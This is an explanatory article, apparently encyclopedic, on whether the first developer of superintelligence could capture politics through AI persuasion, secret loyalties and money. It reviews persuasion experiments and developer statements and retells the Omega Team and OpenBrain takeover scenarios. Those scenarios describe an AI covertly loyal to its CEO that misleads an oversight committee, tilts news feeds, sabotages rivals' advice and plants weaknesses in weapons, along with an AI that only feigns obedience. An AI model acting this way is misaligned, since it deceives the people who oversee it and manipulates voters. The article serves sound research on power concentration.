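# Political capture by AI-driven persuasion: could the first developer of superintelligence take over politics?

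## What the fear is and the argument behind it

Political capture by AI-driven persuasion is a hypothetical way to take power without soldiers. A company or government project is the first to build artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. The people who control it use it to win elections, outmanoeuvre opponents and steer officials until no rival can dislodge them. Parliaments still sit and citizens still vote, but a small group controls the outcomes and cannot be voted out. The wider danger is called power concentration, in which very few people control political decisions and most others lose any effective say.

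Rose Hadshar set out several paths to that end in *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Hadshar is a researcher at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to prepare for very fast AI progress. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she described a version in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins. People accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile, a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment and shape the information everyone else receives.

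Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) lists persuasion, weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence among the capabilities that could help a small group take over a state. The fear of political capture concerns the peaceful ones.

### The basic notions

Superintelligence means AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. That includes political work such as drafting speeches, finding loopholes in election law and predicting which legislators will vote against their party. The first developer is the company, government project or small group within either that reaches superintelligence first.

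The first developer of superintelligence would have little advantage if its rivals built much the same thing a few weeks later. The reason to expect a larger advantage is the intelligence explosion, very fast AI progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI. At present, human researchers direct most of the work and set its pace. Once AI systems can do the whole job, a developer can run many copies of them at once. Their discoveries go into better systems, which do the next round of research faster. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* puts the possible result at a century of technological progress in a few years. At that speed, a rival some months behind could have far less capable AI.

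Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI capabilities that nobody else has, including unreleased models. According to Forethought, this can happen when one project pulls ahead of all the others, or when a few executives or officials inside a project keep its strongest systems for themselves. A mild form already exists, since developers use new models internally for months before releasing them to the public, and employees can use versions without most of the safety restrictions in the public ones.

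A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group while appearing to serve its users. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy. Suppose a minister's office relies on an AI adviser for everything from briefing notes to draft bills. The advice is excellent, but on any bill that affects the adviser's maker, it slightly favors the maker. The maker would then have influence in that office, and in every other office that used the system, without anyone there having agreed to it.

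### Two kinds of "points"

Persuasion is changing what people believe, want or do through communication. In a narrower sense, it means doing so only by giving reasons that people can inspect and reject, unlike manipulation. Researchers measure persuasion by the persuasion effect, the difference in attitude, vote intention or behaviour between people exposed to a persuader and a comparison group.

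In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion by asking people to rate their agreement with a statement of British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation. Each person talked, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who argued for the statement. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something neutral. The persuasion effect is the difference between the groups' average agreement after the conversation, adjusted for their initial ratings. The comparison group is needed because people's second ratings can differ from their first for reasons unrelated to the argument they heard.

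Hackenburg and colleagues report this gap in "percentage points", a common label in the field. Readers can mistake these for shares of the vote, because newspapers use the same words for those. Here a point measures how far the average person moved on an attitude scale, whereas a percentage point of the vote is one voter in every hundred.

Suppose 100 voters each place themselves on a scale from 0 (candidate B) to 100 (candidate A), and vote for A if they are above 50. Fifty are at 20, two are at 48 and forty-eight are at 80. A campaign moves every voter 4 points towards A, but only the two at 48 cross the midpoint. A's share of the vote rises from 48% to 50%, and because both converts had supported B, a 4-point deficit becomes a tie. The same shift would have changed no votes if those two had been at 20, and twenty votes if twenty voters had been at 48. The average change in attitude is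 therefore not enough to work out how many votes changed, because that depends on how many voters were near the midpoint.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, measured both candidate preference and voting intention. In their American experiment, chatbots argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, the 2024 presidential candidates. Likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of candidate preference (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Among everyone who talked with that chatbot, the share who said they would vote for Harris if the election took place that day rose by about 2.1 percentage points after the conversation. Because the two numbers cover different groups, their ratio can't be used to convert preference points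 into votes, and the second number still measures stated intentions rather than votes cast. A remark quoted in Scientific American describes the movement on the preference scale as "a couple of percentage points", which a reader could easily take for votes.

The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. The pro-Harris chatbot's effect on voting for Harris is 3.1 points instead of 2.1 when measured against people who had talked with the pro-Trump chatbot, because the two chatbots moved people in opposite directions. Vote totals can also change without anyone switching sides, if turnout changes. Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot rated their own likelihood of voting 2.4 points higher afterwards, on a separate scale from 0 to 100.

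Some studies count the people who change sides, which is closer to counting votes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that among participants who initially opposed a statement, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of persuaders. These percentages are far larger than the shifts in the American election experiment, but they measure opinions on single policy questions minutes after a conversation, not a choice between two famous candidates.

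### The argument in five premises

The case for taking political capture seriously can be laid out like this:

1. One developer gains a large lead in AI and has the strongest systems to itself.
2. Its AI persuades better than the best humans, across real settings and not only in one test.
3. That advantage moves enough real votes to decide elections.
4. The developer has further means of influence, through its products, its systems' advice to officials, and its money.
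5. Political success becomes control that later elections cannot undo.

If the premises hold, a first developer could gain lasting political control by influence alone.

The argument needs premise 1 because a persuader available to everyone would give nobody a monopoly. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes Hackenburg and colleagues on two possible outcomes. AI that beats expert persuaders could bring "a consolidation of influence among already-powerful actors". If it became cheap and widely available, it could instead help small charities, grassroots activists and people who represent themselves in court against better-funded rivals.

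Premises 2 and 3 need different evidence. Premise 2 is about ability, which a contest between persuaders can test. In an electorate, which is the subject of premise 3, the result also depends on how many voters the persuader reaches, how long the change lasts, what the other side does in the meantime and how close the race already was. Reach alone makes a large difference. An effect of 2 percentage points among people who talk with a chatbot is an effect of 0.2 points nationally if one voter in ten talks with it, and the full 2 points if every voter does.

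Premise 4 does not concern voters at large. An 80,000 Hours profile gives the example of a lobbying campaign tailored to each member of Congress, with offers of money and of superhuman AI help with re-election. It also raises the possibility that AI advisers could favour the companies that built them, either by design or because nobody thought carefully about how their training would skew them.

Premise 5 covers the step from winning power to keeping it. Many parties win one election and lose the next, so capture requires that the winners, or the developer behind them, use their time in office or period of strong influence to reach a position from which voters cannot remove them.

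The argument does not need all five premises. It always needs the first and the last. Between them it needs one working route to political success, and there are two on offer: the electoral route, which takes premises 2 and 3 together, and the route through premise 4. In compact form, the conclusion requires

1 and 5 and ((2 and 3) or 4).

Premise 2 would also help the developer on the second route, since an AI that argues better than any lobbyist could lobby very effectively. But money and control of a widely used product give a developer influence even if its AI argues no better than a skilled human. Proof that chatbots barely move votes would therefore close only the electoral route. Likewise, a strict ban on AI advice in government would not stop persuasion aimed at voters. Defeating the whole argument requires refuting premise 1 or premise 5, or closing both routes.

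An example with made-up numbers shows how much the "or" matters. Suppose a reader grants the lead and gives the electoral route a 20% chance of working and the other route a 40% chance. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.6), or 52%. They probably aren't, because the same AI would be working on both and would tend to succeed or fail at both. That lowers the figure towards 40%, the chance of the likelier route alone. The calculation also leaves out the case where neither route is enough by itself but the two together are, which would raise the figure. 80,000 Hours expects wealth, political power and control over information to reinforce one another.

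How strong premise 2 has to be is debatable. Alex Kastner's fictional scenario of a chief executive's quiet rise to power features an AI that is superhuman at politics. But he tentatively thinks an AI only as good as the best human politicians would be enough, if it also knew what every human actor wants and knows and could coordinate its influence on all of them.

### What the argument assumes about the AI and its owner

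The argument is about people who use AI that obeys them, so it assumes that developers solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend, at least well enough for the system to work faithfully for whoever controls it. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, Kastner's scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, states this assumption openly. It adds a second, that confidently checking an AI's goals is harder than instilling them, because otherwise someone would catch the plot in progress. The AI Futures Project concedes that the two assumptions are in tension, since if nobody can tell what goals an AI has, it is hard to see how its makers could be sure they gave it the right ones. The second assumption matters most where the plan depends on secret loyalties, because a developer that relies on money and openly partisan campaigning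 has less to hide.

Forethought's argument assumes less about the AI's obedience. An AI that only pretends to obey could still help its owner into power, though the owner would keep that power only until the AI turned on him. To outsiders, the early stages would look the same whether the AI was obeying or pretending to.

The other assumption is that someone is willing to seize power. The AI Futures Project assumes a power-hungry chief executive and leaves readers to judge how doubtful that is. Forethought also considers heads of state and senior officials. It suggests that many of those who might seize power would not have planned to from the start, and would act only if they found themselves in a position where it looked easy.

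This fear is easily confused with two others. One is foreign disinformation, which relies on widely available tools, so its sponsors have no exclusive lead and no obvious way to end up governing the country they target. The other is AI seizing power for itself, which 80,000 Hours treats as a separate problem because no human, including the developer, would be in control.

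## Who has voiced the fear, and two scenarios that spell it out

One of the best-known accounts of AI winning power through political skill is about an AI that acts for itself. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described several "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, including hacking, strategy, making money and social manipulation. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, gain support and get people to do what it wanted.

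Two of Bostrom's points apply equally to an AI that obeys an owner. First, a superpower is relative to other agents, so it disappears if rivals' AIs are just as good. Second, one skill can produce others, since an AI that is very good at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacks. A developer whose systems are poor at politics might therefore not have to wait long for better ones.

Bostrom also asked whether the frontrunner in AI would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so large that no rival could effectively contest its power. Political capture might require a smaller lead, because the developer would have to beat parties and lobbyists rather than armies.

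### What the developers have said

The founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, worried about particular people. In May 2015, before the company existed, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles this and other emails released through the lawsuit between the two men and in OpenAI's own posts. A year later, Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

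By September 2017, OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company, and two of them, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, had begun to worry about Musk. They told him in an email that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people.) OpenAI's goal, they wrote, was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They said that Musk feared Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, could create one, and that they shared his fear. They therefore thought it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* credits the line about Hassabis to Musk, but Sutskever and Brockman wrote it. OpenAI (2024)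 published the exchange while Musk was suing the company, and chose which messages to print, so the selection probably favours its side.

Musk had given a milder account of his plans a week earlier. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence. Sutskever and Brockman doubted that he would let go once the company was making real progress. He had also told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed because they thought that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual in it. Their argument is about exclusive access, since the threat of resignation restrains a leader only while the project needs the people who might resign.

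Musk replied nine minutes after the email that he'd had enough and that discussions were over. The email also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his "political goals". It does not mention elections or persuasion. The email is good evidence that people building the technology took one-man control seriously as early as 2017, though only weak evidence about how that person would gain power over anyone outside the company.

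In October 2023, Altman wrote that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this "may lead to some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, which offers no argument for the prediction. If he is right, premise 2 of the argument, that AI persuades better than the best humans, would come true early. But this might happen before an intelligence explosion had put one developer far ahead. Several companies would then have persuasive AI to use against one another, which could make it harder for any one of them to capture politics.

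Two years later, Altman described the future he thinks most likely in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). In that future, access is shared rather than exclusive. OpenAI puts "a really great superintelligence in the hands of everybody", and everyone works out how to improve the world with it. According to the episode's description, he worries more about AI persuading people by accident than about an intentional takeover. Accidental persuasion could greatly change a country's politics, but it would not be capture unless some group gained control from it.

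Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also raised the subject with political scientists in a 2023 essay in the *Journal of Democracy*.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has named companies like his own as a danger. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, after discussing authoritarian governments, he writes that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He argues that these companies control large data centres, train the most advanced models and know best how to use them, and that some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. He writes that they could "use their AI products to brainwash their massive consumer user base". He wants the public to be alert to this and thinks the governance of AI companies deserves a lot of scrutiny.

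Of all these statements, Amodei's comes closest to the fear of political capture, because it describes a single actor with persuasive power, a huge audience and superior expertise. "Brainwash" is a strong word, though, given that the chatbots in Lin and colleagues' American election experiment moved people by a few points on a 100-point scale. In February 2026, Amodei used milder language, telling an interviewer that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was becoming concentrated, "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

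Neither Altman nor Amodei offers a measurement, so their remarks are weak evidence of what AI can do. They are better evidence that the people who would hold this power think someone could misuse it. Two works of fiction give the most detailed step-by-step accounts of how that might happen.

### The Omega Team

Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, opens his book *Life 3.0* (2017) with the story of the Omega Team, a secret group inside an AI company. The details here come from the reprint in the magazine Nautilus, *The Last Invention of Man*. The group's members believe that if they do not build general AI first, someone less idealistic will. They keep their work secret because they also believe that powerful governments would do almost anything to stop them or steal their code.

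Their AI, Prometheus, is bad at many things that people do easily, including social skills, but very good at programming AI systems. One Friday morning, the team has it start improving itself. It finishes its first redesign within an hour, and by nightfall it is good enough to earn money.

**Money.** The Omegas first earn money on an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. Prometheus writes programs to do the tasks, and every dollar spent on rented computers brings in more than two. The team caps this income at about $1 million a day to avoid attention. It then launches a media company selling animated series that cost almost nothing to make. The company takes in $10 million a day after one month and over $100 million a day after three. Hired screenwriters and fake suppliers in remote towns hide where the series really come from.

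**Technology and jobs.** Over the next two years, Prometheus designs better computers, which the Omegas keep for themselves. It also designs new batteries, drugs and robots, which the Omegas sell through seemingly unrelated companies. The robots replace most workers in manufacturing, farming and transport. The companies then spend much of their profit on community projects, often hiring displaced workers. Local politicians get donations and some of the credit.

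**Trust.** Within a year of the first launch, the media company has added free news channels that carry no advertising and deliberately lose money. They hire excellent journalists and expose real scandals. In divided countries, the Omegas run a separate channel for each side and make the channels appear to have different owners. They also buy existing channels and, on Prometheus's advice, pay bribes. Their channels become the most trusted in the world.

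The main campaign of political persuasion begins only about two years after the launch, and much of it looks like good television. Documentaries give viewers in two hostile countries a fairer picture of how their conflict began, and popular shows include likeable characters from the other side. Prometheus also makes series of educational videos, each of which changes the viewer's mind a little and makes them want to watch the next.

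**Political movements.** Support grows for a programme of democracy, lower taxes, smaller social and military budgets, free trade, open borders and socially responsible companies. Each policy has a hidden use. Most weaken the state, democracy gives the Omegas' business empire more influence over who leads, and the responsible companies take over services that governments used to provide.

**Government.** Parties with this programme win landslides in one country after another, with candidates whom Prometheus has picked and groomed. Most voters say their lives are getting better. Tegmark explains that winning them over is cheap because the poorest half of humanity had earned only about 4% of the world's income, so the owners of most new technology could easily afford to double what they had.

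The Omegas keep power because elected offices stop mattering. The Humanitarian Alliance, a charity funded by their companies, eventually has a larger budget than all governments combined and gradually takes on the work of a world government. Voters could still throw out the ruling parties, but the Omegas would still control jobs, schools and news. The takeover also involves some violence, as a few dictators who refuse to be bought fall to carefully arranged coups and uprisings.

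### The chief executive behind the throne

In Alex Kastner's scenario for the AI Futures Project, published in October 2025, everyone knows that OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is ahead. The dates and the speed of progress come from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same group. Kastner assumes that alignment works, that AI goals are hard to check, that the chief executive is power-hungry, and that one company and one country have a commanding lead. He thinks that if several teams stayed close together, it would be harder for any one of them to act alone against government and civil society.

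In the summer of 2027, OpenBrain's AI systems do most of its research. The chief executive expects the government to take notice soon and perhaps nationalise the company or regulate it out of existence. He wants the best future for humankind, and he also likes being in control. He gets past the company's internal safeguards and has its AI build a secret loyalty to him into the next AI systems.

Later that year the President sets up an oversight committee of officials and company representatives, which decides by vote. Formally, the chief executive loses power, because he is now one member among several and no longer has special access. But the committee depends on the AI. When some members consider taking more power for themselves, the AI exaggerates the risks and talks them out of it.

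At the start of 2028, OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its American rivals. The AI and the committee lobby for a single national project, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The President agrees, and the rivals lose their computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals' chief executives suspect that the AI has a hidden loyalty and win the right to test for one, but the tests find nothing. Their complaints look like envy to the government, and they are in fact partly motivated by envy.

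By late 2028, the AI is in use throughout the economy, the government and the armed forces. It writes the chief executive's speeches and tells him what to post. It helps everyone else with this too, but it gives him and his allies better advice and quietly gives his rivals poor help at important moments. It also runs most social media feeds or writes their code, and it uses this to show people slightly more good news about him and slightly less bad news. A politician with close ties to him wins the presidential election and makes him a special adviser.

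From then on he gradually replaces the President's other advisers with people loyal to him. He resolves a crisis that the President has mishandled. Congress passes a disastrous law and backs down when he urges it to. China's diplomats negotiate with him first, and the two presidents then meet for a ceremony. Kastner compares him to a shogun, the military ruler who governed Japan while an emperor kept the title. The AI has also left hidden weaknesses in the army's autonomous weapons, so a coup would be possible but unnecessary. An earlier version ended in a military coup, but Kastner changed it because he thought an AI able to disempower the army could probably find a less heavy-handed way.

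Members of the AI Futures Project have guessed at the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator. Their guesses range from 2% to 20%, "conditional on avoiding AI takeover", so they apply only to futures in which AI does not seize power for itself. For a reader who thinks there is a 50% chance that it will, the overall range is 1% to 10%.

The range also covers every way a chief executive might use AI to become dictator, including force, and Kastner considers the plot of his story one of a few that seem about equally likely. But it leaves out takeovers by a small group, and including them would raise the total. The range is therefore not an estimate of how likely political capture by persuasion is.

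### What does the work in each story

| Premise | Omega Team | OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exclusive lead | Large and secret | Three to six months, until the government closes the rival projects |
| 2. Superhuman persuasion | News, documentaries, courses and entertainment | Personal advice to officials, and slightly tilted feeds |
| 3. Votes | Landslides in many countries | An ally wins one presidential election |
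| 4. Other means of influence | Profits, jobs, donations, bribes and ownership of the media | Secret loyalties, control of data centres, and advice to everyone |
| 5. Lasting control | A private body takes over the work of governments | Loyal advisers surround a powerless President |

The two stories differ mainly in how the developer gets from the first premise to the last.

The Omegas win through elections, but it is hard to tell how much of their success is due to persuasion, because they have already made most voters better off. A company that provided jobs, schools and excellent free news would be popular even if its films were no more persuasive than anyone else's. Persuasion matters most for the stranger part of the plan, getting grateful people to support a programme that dismantles their governments. Without it, the Omegas might have ended up as a very popular conglomerate in a world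 that still had strong states.

OpenBrain's chief executive depends much less on voters. The committee backs down and the rival projects close before the election. Those two steps depend on a handful of committee members, the President and some officials, nearly all of whom take advice from the same AI. The friendly winner in 2028 is useful to the chief executive, but another winner would also have been taking advice from that AI. The story therefore relies mainly on the route through premise 4. Hidden loyalties let the chief executive influence decisions that are formally other people's, as money does for the Omegas.

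Kastner adds that the loyalties would not have to be secret. A chief executive could have the guidelines for the AI's behaviour written to settle unclear cases in his favour, and staff who noticed might agree with him or feel unable to object. Exclusive access to the strongest AI might also be enough by itself.

The two owners also take different risks with their AI. The Omegas are not sure what goals Prometheus will develop, so they keep it off the internet. They even decide against selling computer games, because the games would have to run on customers' machines, where Prometheus's code might escape. They can still persuade the public, because they can release a finished film without releasing the AI that made it. OpenBrain's method requires the AI to advise people individually, so the AI has to be deployed everywhere. OpenBrain's owner therefore depends entirely on the AI being loyal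 to him, which he cannot check.

### Would mild manipulation be enough?

Some readers of Kastner's scenario thought the manipulation was too mild to cause such a large change. In the comments under the AI Futures Project post, one reader guessed that slightly worse advice for opponents and slightly kinder coverage of the chief executive would improve his chances by no more than "a Bayes factor of 10". A Bayes factor of 10 multiplies the odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't) by ten.

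A tenfold increase in the odds raises a probability of 0.2% to about 2%, 1% to about 9%, and 9% to about 50%. The reader thought that an executive without secretly loyal AI had much less than a 9% chance of success. If the chance were about 10%, the reader added, that would be a serious problem in itself and the secret loyalty would be a distraction.

This is a reasonable objection to calling the plot likely, but a much weaker argument that the danger is negligible, because a rise from 0.2% to 2% would be enough to reach the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range.

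The same reader noted that TikTok could also have tilted its feed a few years ago, but did not think the Chinese-owned app could have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in power, even one who started from as strong a position as the chief executive. It is hard to shift the balance of power far without the losers noticing that something is wrong. An AI that pushed harder would need a huge operation to discredit its critics, which would be a different plot from one too subtle to detect. Altman described a commercial version of this constraint on Conversations with Tyler, saying that taking payment to rank a worse hotel above a better one would probably be catastrophic for ChatGPT's relationship with its users.

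Kastner replied that the AI's nudges could reach people all over the internet and be tailored to each person's emotional triggers. He argued that social media and disinformation already shape many people's opinions, and that a superintelligence could do so far more effectively. He also pointed out that the chief executive could take credit for the AI's benefits and would start with power and prestige. That last point may be the stronger reply, because it raises the starting odds without changing the reader's factor of ten.

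Another commenter argued that numbers could make up for skill. A single humanoid robot would have to be vastly superhuman to defeat the US army, but a million robots that were merely expert fighters could probably do it. OpenBrain's AI runs as millions of copies, so by the same reasoning it could succeed in politics even if each copy were no better than a top human politician. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of numbers in persuasion, because a million soldiers can fight at once, whereas a voter has limited attention and a thousandth message is unlikely to add much to the first few hundred.

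The reader who had raised the objection then partly withdrew it. The reader had assumed the AI was only somewhat better than humans at politics, but *AI 2027* rates it as "wildly superhuman", and the reader thought an AI that good would succeed at this sort of manipulation more often than not. The rating is part of the fiction, though, so it only clarifies what the story assumes and leaves open whether such skill is possible. The reader knew people who doubt that AI will become that good at politics in the first few years of an intelligence explosion, and who also doubt that extreme political skill would be all that useful.

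One commenter raised a separate objection to the scenes with officials, having seen plenty of research on nudging large groups of people but no evidence that an AI could get a particular person to do a particular thing. OpenBrain's plot depends on an AI doing this, first with the committee and then with the President.

An AI might also sway decisions without persuading anyone in conversation. Another commenter suggested that a system doing a company's research could bias its experiments to favour the decision it wanted. The commenter also thought that some real power struggles, such as the one at OpenAI in 2023, could easily have gone the other way. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* recounts that the board fired Altman and that he was back within days, after a change of board. In a dispute that close, biased advice to two or three board members could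 matter more than months of biased news feeds.

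## When political influence becomes capture

Much of what the Omega Team and OpenBrain's chief executive do is ordinary politics. They pay for good journalism, advise politicians and back candidates whom people like. Other steps, such as the bribes and the hidden loyalties, are plainly wrong. For everything in between, we need to ask separately whether the influence was manipulative and whether voters could still remove the people behind it.

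### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish kinds of influence by how they affect the target's power to decide. In their example, the manager of a car dealership wants her sales staff to work late. If she argues that summer customers shop later, or offers overtime pay, she is persuading them, because they know what she wants and can refuse. If she holds a gun to their heads, she is coercing them, because she has removed every acceptable alternative, though they still understand why they gave in. If the gun is a convincing fake, she is manipulating them, because they decide based on a false belief she has created.

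On this account, manipulation is hidden influence on another person's decisions, and it doesn't require a lie. Suppose your friends know that you think you should drink less. They post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you stay sober that evening. By this definition, your friends manipulated you, even though you did what you thought best, because they secretly steered a decision that seemed to be your own. If they had openly waved martinis at you, you could have weighed the temptation like any other.

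The hiding must be intentional. Exploiting people's weaknesses and targeting them individually are the usual methods, but they aren't strictly necessary. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) does, however, include both in its definition of online manipulation.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, starts from the AI's output instead. It treats rational persuasion and manipulation as two kinds of persuasion, both involving output that is likely to shape what people believe, prefer or do. Rationally persuasive output does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making.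 This definition of manipulative output requires neither secrecy nor intent. A later Google DeepMind paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), does describe manipulation as deliberate.

El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the two branches are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence for exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session. Akbulut and colleagues met the same difficulty when they tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. They counted the model's manipulative cues and measured how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour, but they called the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments might have caused some of the change. The frequency of manipulative cues also did not consistently predict how successfully the model persuaded people. So even a complete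 record of an AI's conversations with voters might not show how many votes it had won by manipulation.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter, uses a much broader definition, which includes any attempt to shift people's beliefs, preferences, emotions, attention or identity to get them to do what the persuader wants. It covers deception, building relationships, inventing ideologies and reshaping common knowledge, meaning what everybody knows that everybody else knows. Common knowledge matters in politics because people who privately dislike a government may stay quiet until they learn how many others feel the same. An AI could keep them from learning this without changing anyone's opinion of the government. A UK AI Security Institute talk, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, instead lists deception, persuasion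 and relationship-seeking as three separate abilities.

The broad definition of persuasion is better for estimating danger, since someone trying to gain power will use whatever works. But it is a poor guide to legitimacy because it groups fair arguments with lies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses the narrow definition and complains that people often confuse persuasion with manipulation.

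### What counts as capture

Under political capture, elections continue but can no longer remove the small group that controls political outcomes. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, borrow from the sociologist Max Weber and define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. By that standard, a developer controls an outcome if it would get its way even if most voters and officials opposed it. A developer that always agreed with the majority would also always get its way, but it might have no power.

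Three more familiar events resemble capture in some respects:

| | Who controls what | Elections | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral victory | A party holds elected offices for a term | Continue, and decide who governs | Defeat at the next election |
| Regulatory capture | An industry steers the agency meant to supervise it | Continue, and can bring in reformers | New officials or a new law |
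| Coup | A small group seizes the state illegally, usually with force or the threat of it | Often stop or lose their meaning | An uprising, another coup or a negotiated return to elections |
| Political capture | A small group controls political outcomes in general | Continue, but cannot remove the group | Something other than a vote |

An AI company that wrote its own safety rules through a friendly agency would have achieved regulatory capture. It would still be far from political capture if it lost fights over taxes, courts and foreign policy. Regulatory capture could lead to political capture, though, if the company blocked rules that would have limited its political influence.

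Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a situation in which AI helps one actor or a small group acquire power, they use that power to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Political capture is one way this could happen, but their framework also covers coups and military domination, where elections may stop altogether. Because they are concerned with the disempowerment of most people worldwide, capturing a single medium-sized country would probably not meet their threshold.

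None of these definitions of capture includes manipulation. A group could use honest arguments to reach a position from which voters cannot remove it, while a campaign that won an election by lying could still lose the next one.

### Five hard cases

Suppose an assistant gives voters only true arguments, all for the same candidate. Each answer could count as rational persuasion under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. But they also list cherry-picking, which means leaving out relevant information or sharing it selectively, as a way of altering the environment in which people choose. They rate the risk of harm from such alterations as intermediate.

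Whether an AI assistant is persuading voters or manipulating them depends on what they believe it is. Voters expect a chatbot with a campaign's name on it to argue for that campaign, as a canvasser would. If an assistant claims to be neutral but its developer has secretly told it to help one candidate, it fits the definition of hidden influence that Susser and colleagues use. Both assistants could produce exactly the same sentences, so reading the text may not be enough to tell persuasion from manipulation.

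**Better advice for a favoured candidate.** A developer might give its preferred candidate better strategic advice than the rival can get. The campaign need not mislead voters, just as it need not if it hires a brilliant human strategist. If the rival has bought what it believes is the same service, the developer is deceiving the rival. There may be no manipulation if the developer openly refuses to serve the rival, and the complaint then has to be about unequal access. Winning one election this way is not capture, but it would become capture if nobody could win without the developer's help, because the developer could then choose who was able to govern and make demands of every party.

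Suppose a voter asks an AI assistant which issues matter most in an election, and it always puts taxes and crime before health care, though nobody planned this. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a similar example, in which the topics an AI raises first anchor the user's idea of what is important. Under their definition, this could be manipulative output if it exploits a bias and damages people's judgement. Susser and colleagues would say it is not manipulation, because people expect accidents to shape their choices, unlike secret meddling by someone else.

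An AI's political lean would move just as many votes if it were accidental, although intent matters for blame. The hidden influence becomes intentional once the developer has measured the lean and quietly kept it because it helps a favoured party. But an accidental lean gives nobody control until someone can steer it.

A candidate might win fairly with AI help and then govern in the developer's interest. If voters knew about the connection, they got roughly what they chose. If the candidate had secretly promised the developer favours, that secret promise is the deception, whatever part AI played in the campaign. Either way, a government that favours its backers for one term is a familiar problem, and voters can remove it at the next election.

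The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that representative democracy can avoid relations of inferiority if citizens keep enough control over decisions. In *Rescuing Democratic Representation From Equal Influence*, Bistagnino (2025) questions whether his model adequately accounts for representation as a continuing relationship. If she is right, a fair vote count cannot settle whether influence has become capture, because much depends on whether the winner still answers to citizens after the election.

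Some voters may freely choose to follow an AI's recommendation. People already follow endorsements from unions, newspapers and friends, and Susser and colleagues do not think autonomy requires freedom from influence. If a voter knows who built the AI, asks for its reasons, checks them elsewhere and then follows its advice, she has made her own decision.

Following an AI assistant's voting advice becomes a problem when many people do it. Suppose 30% of voters follow one assistant and the rest split evenly. Whichever candidate it recommends wins by 65% to 35%. The assistant's owner can then pick the winner, even if each of those voters is choosing freely. Whether this amounts to control depends on whether they would notice and stop following the assistant if it started recommending bad candidates. If they would, the owner can direct their votes only while the recommendations are good.

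### Is it fair to win with true arguments that nobody can match?

The hardest disagreement is over persuasion that involves no lies or hidden sponsors. For example, an AI might openly campaign for one candidate and make only true claims, while no rival has an AI nearly as good.

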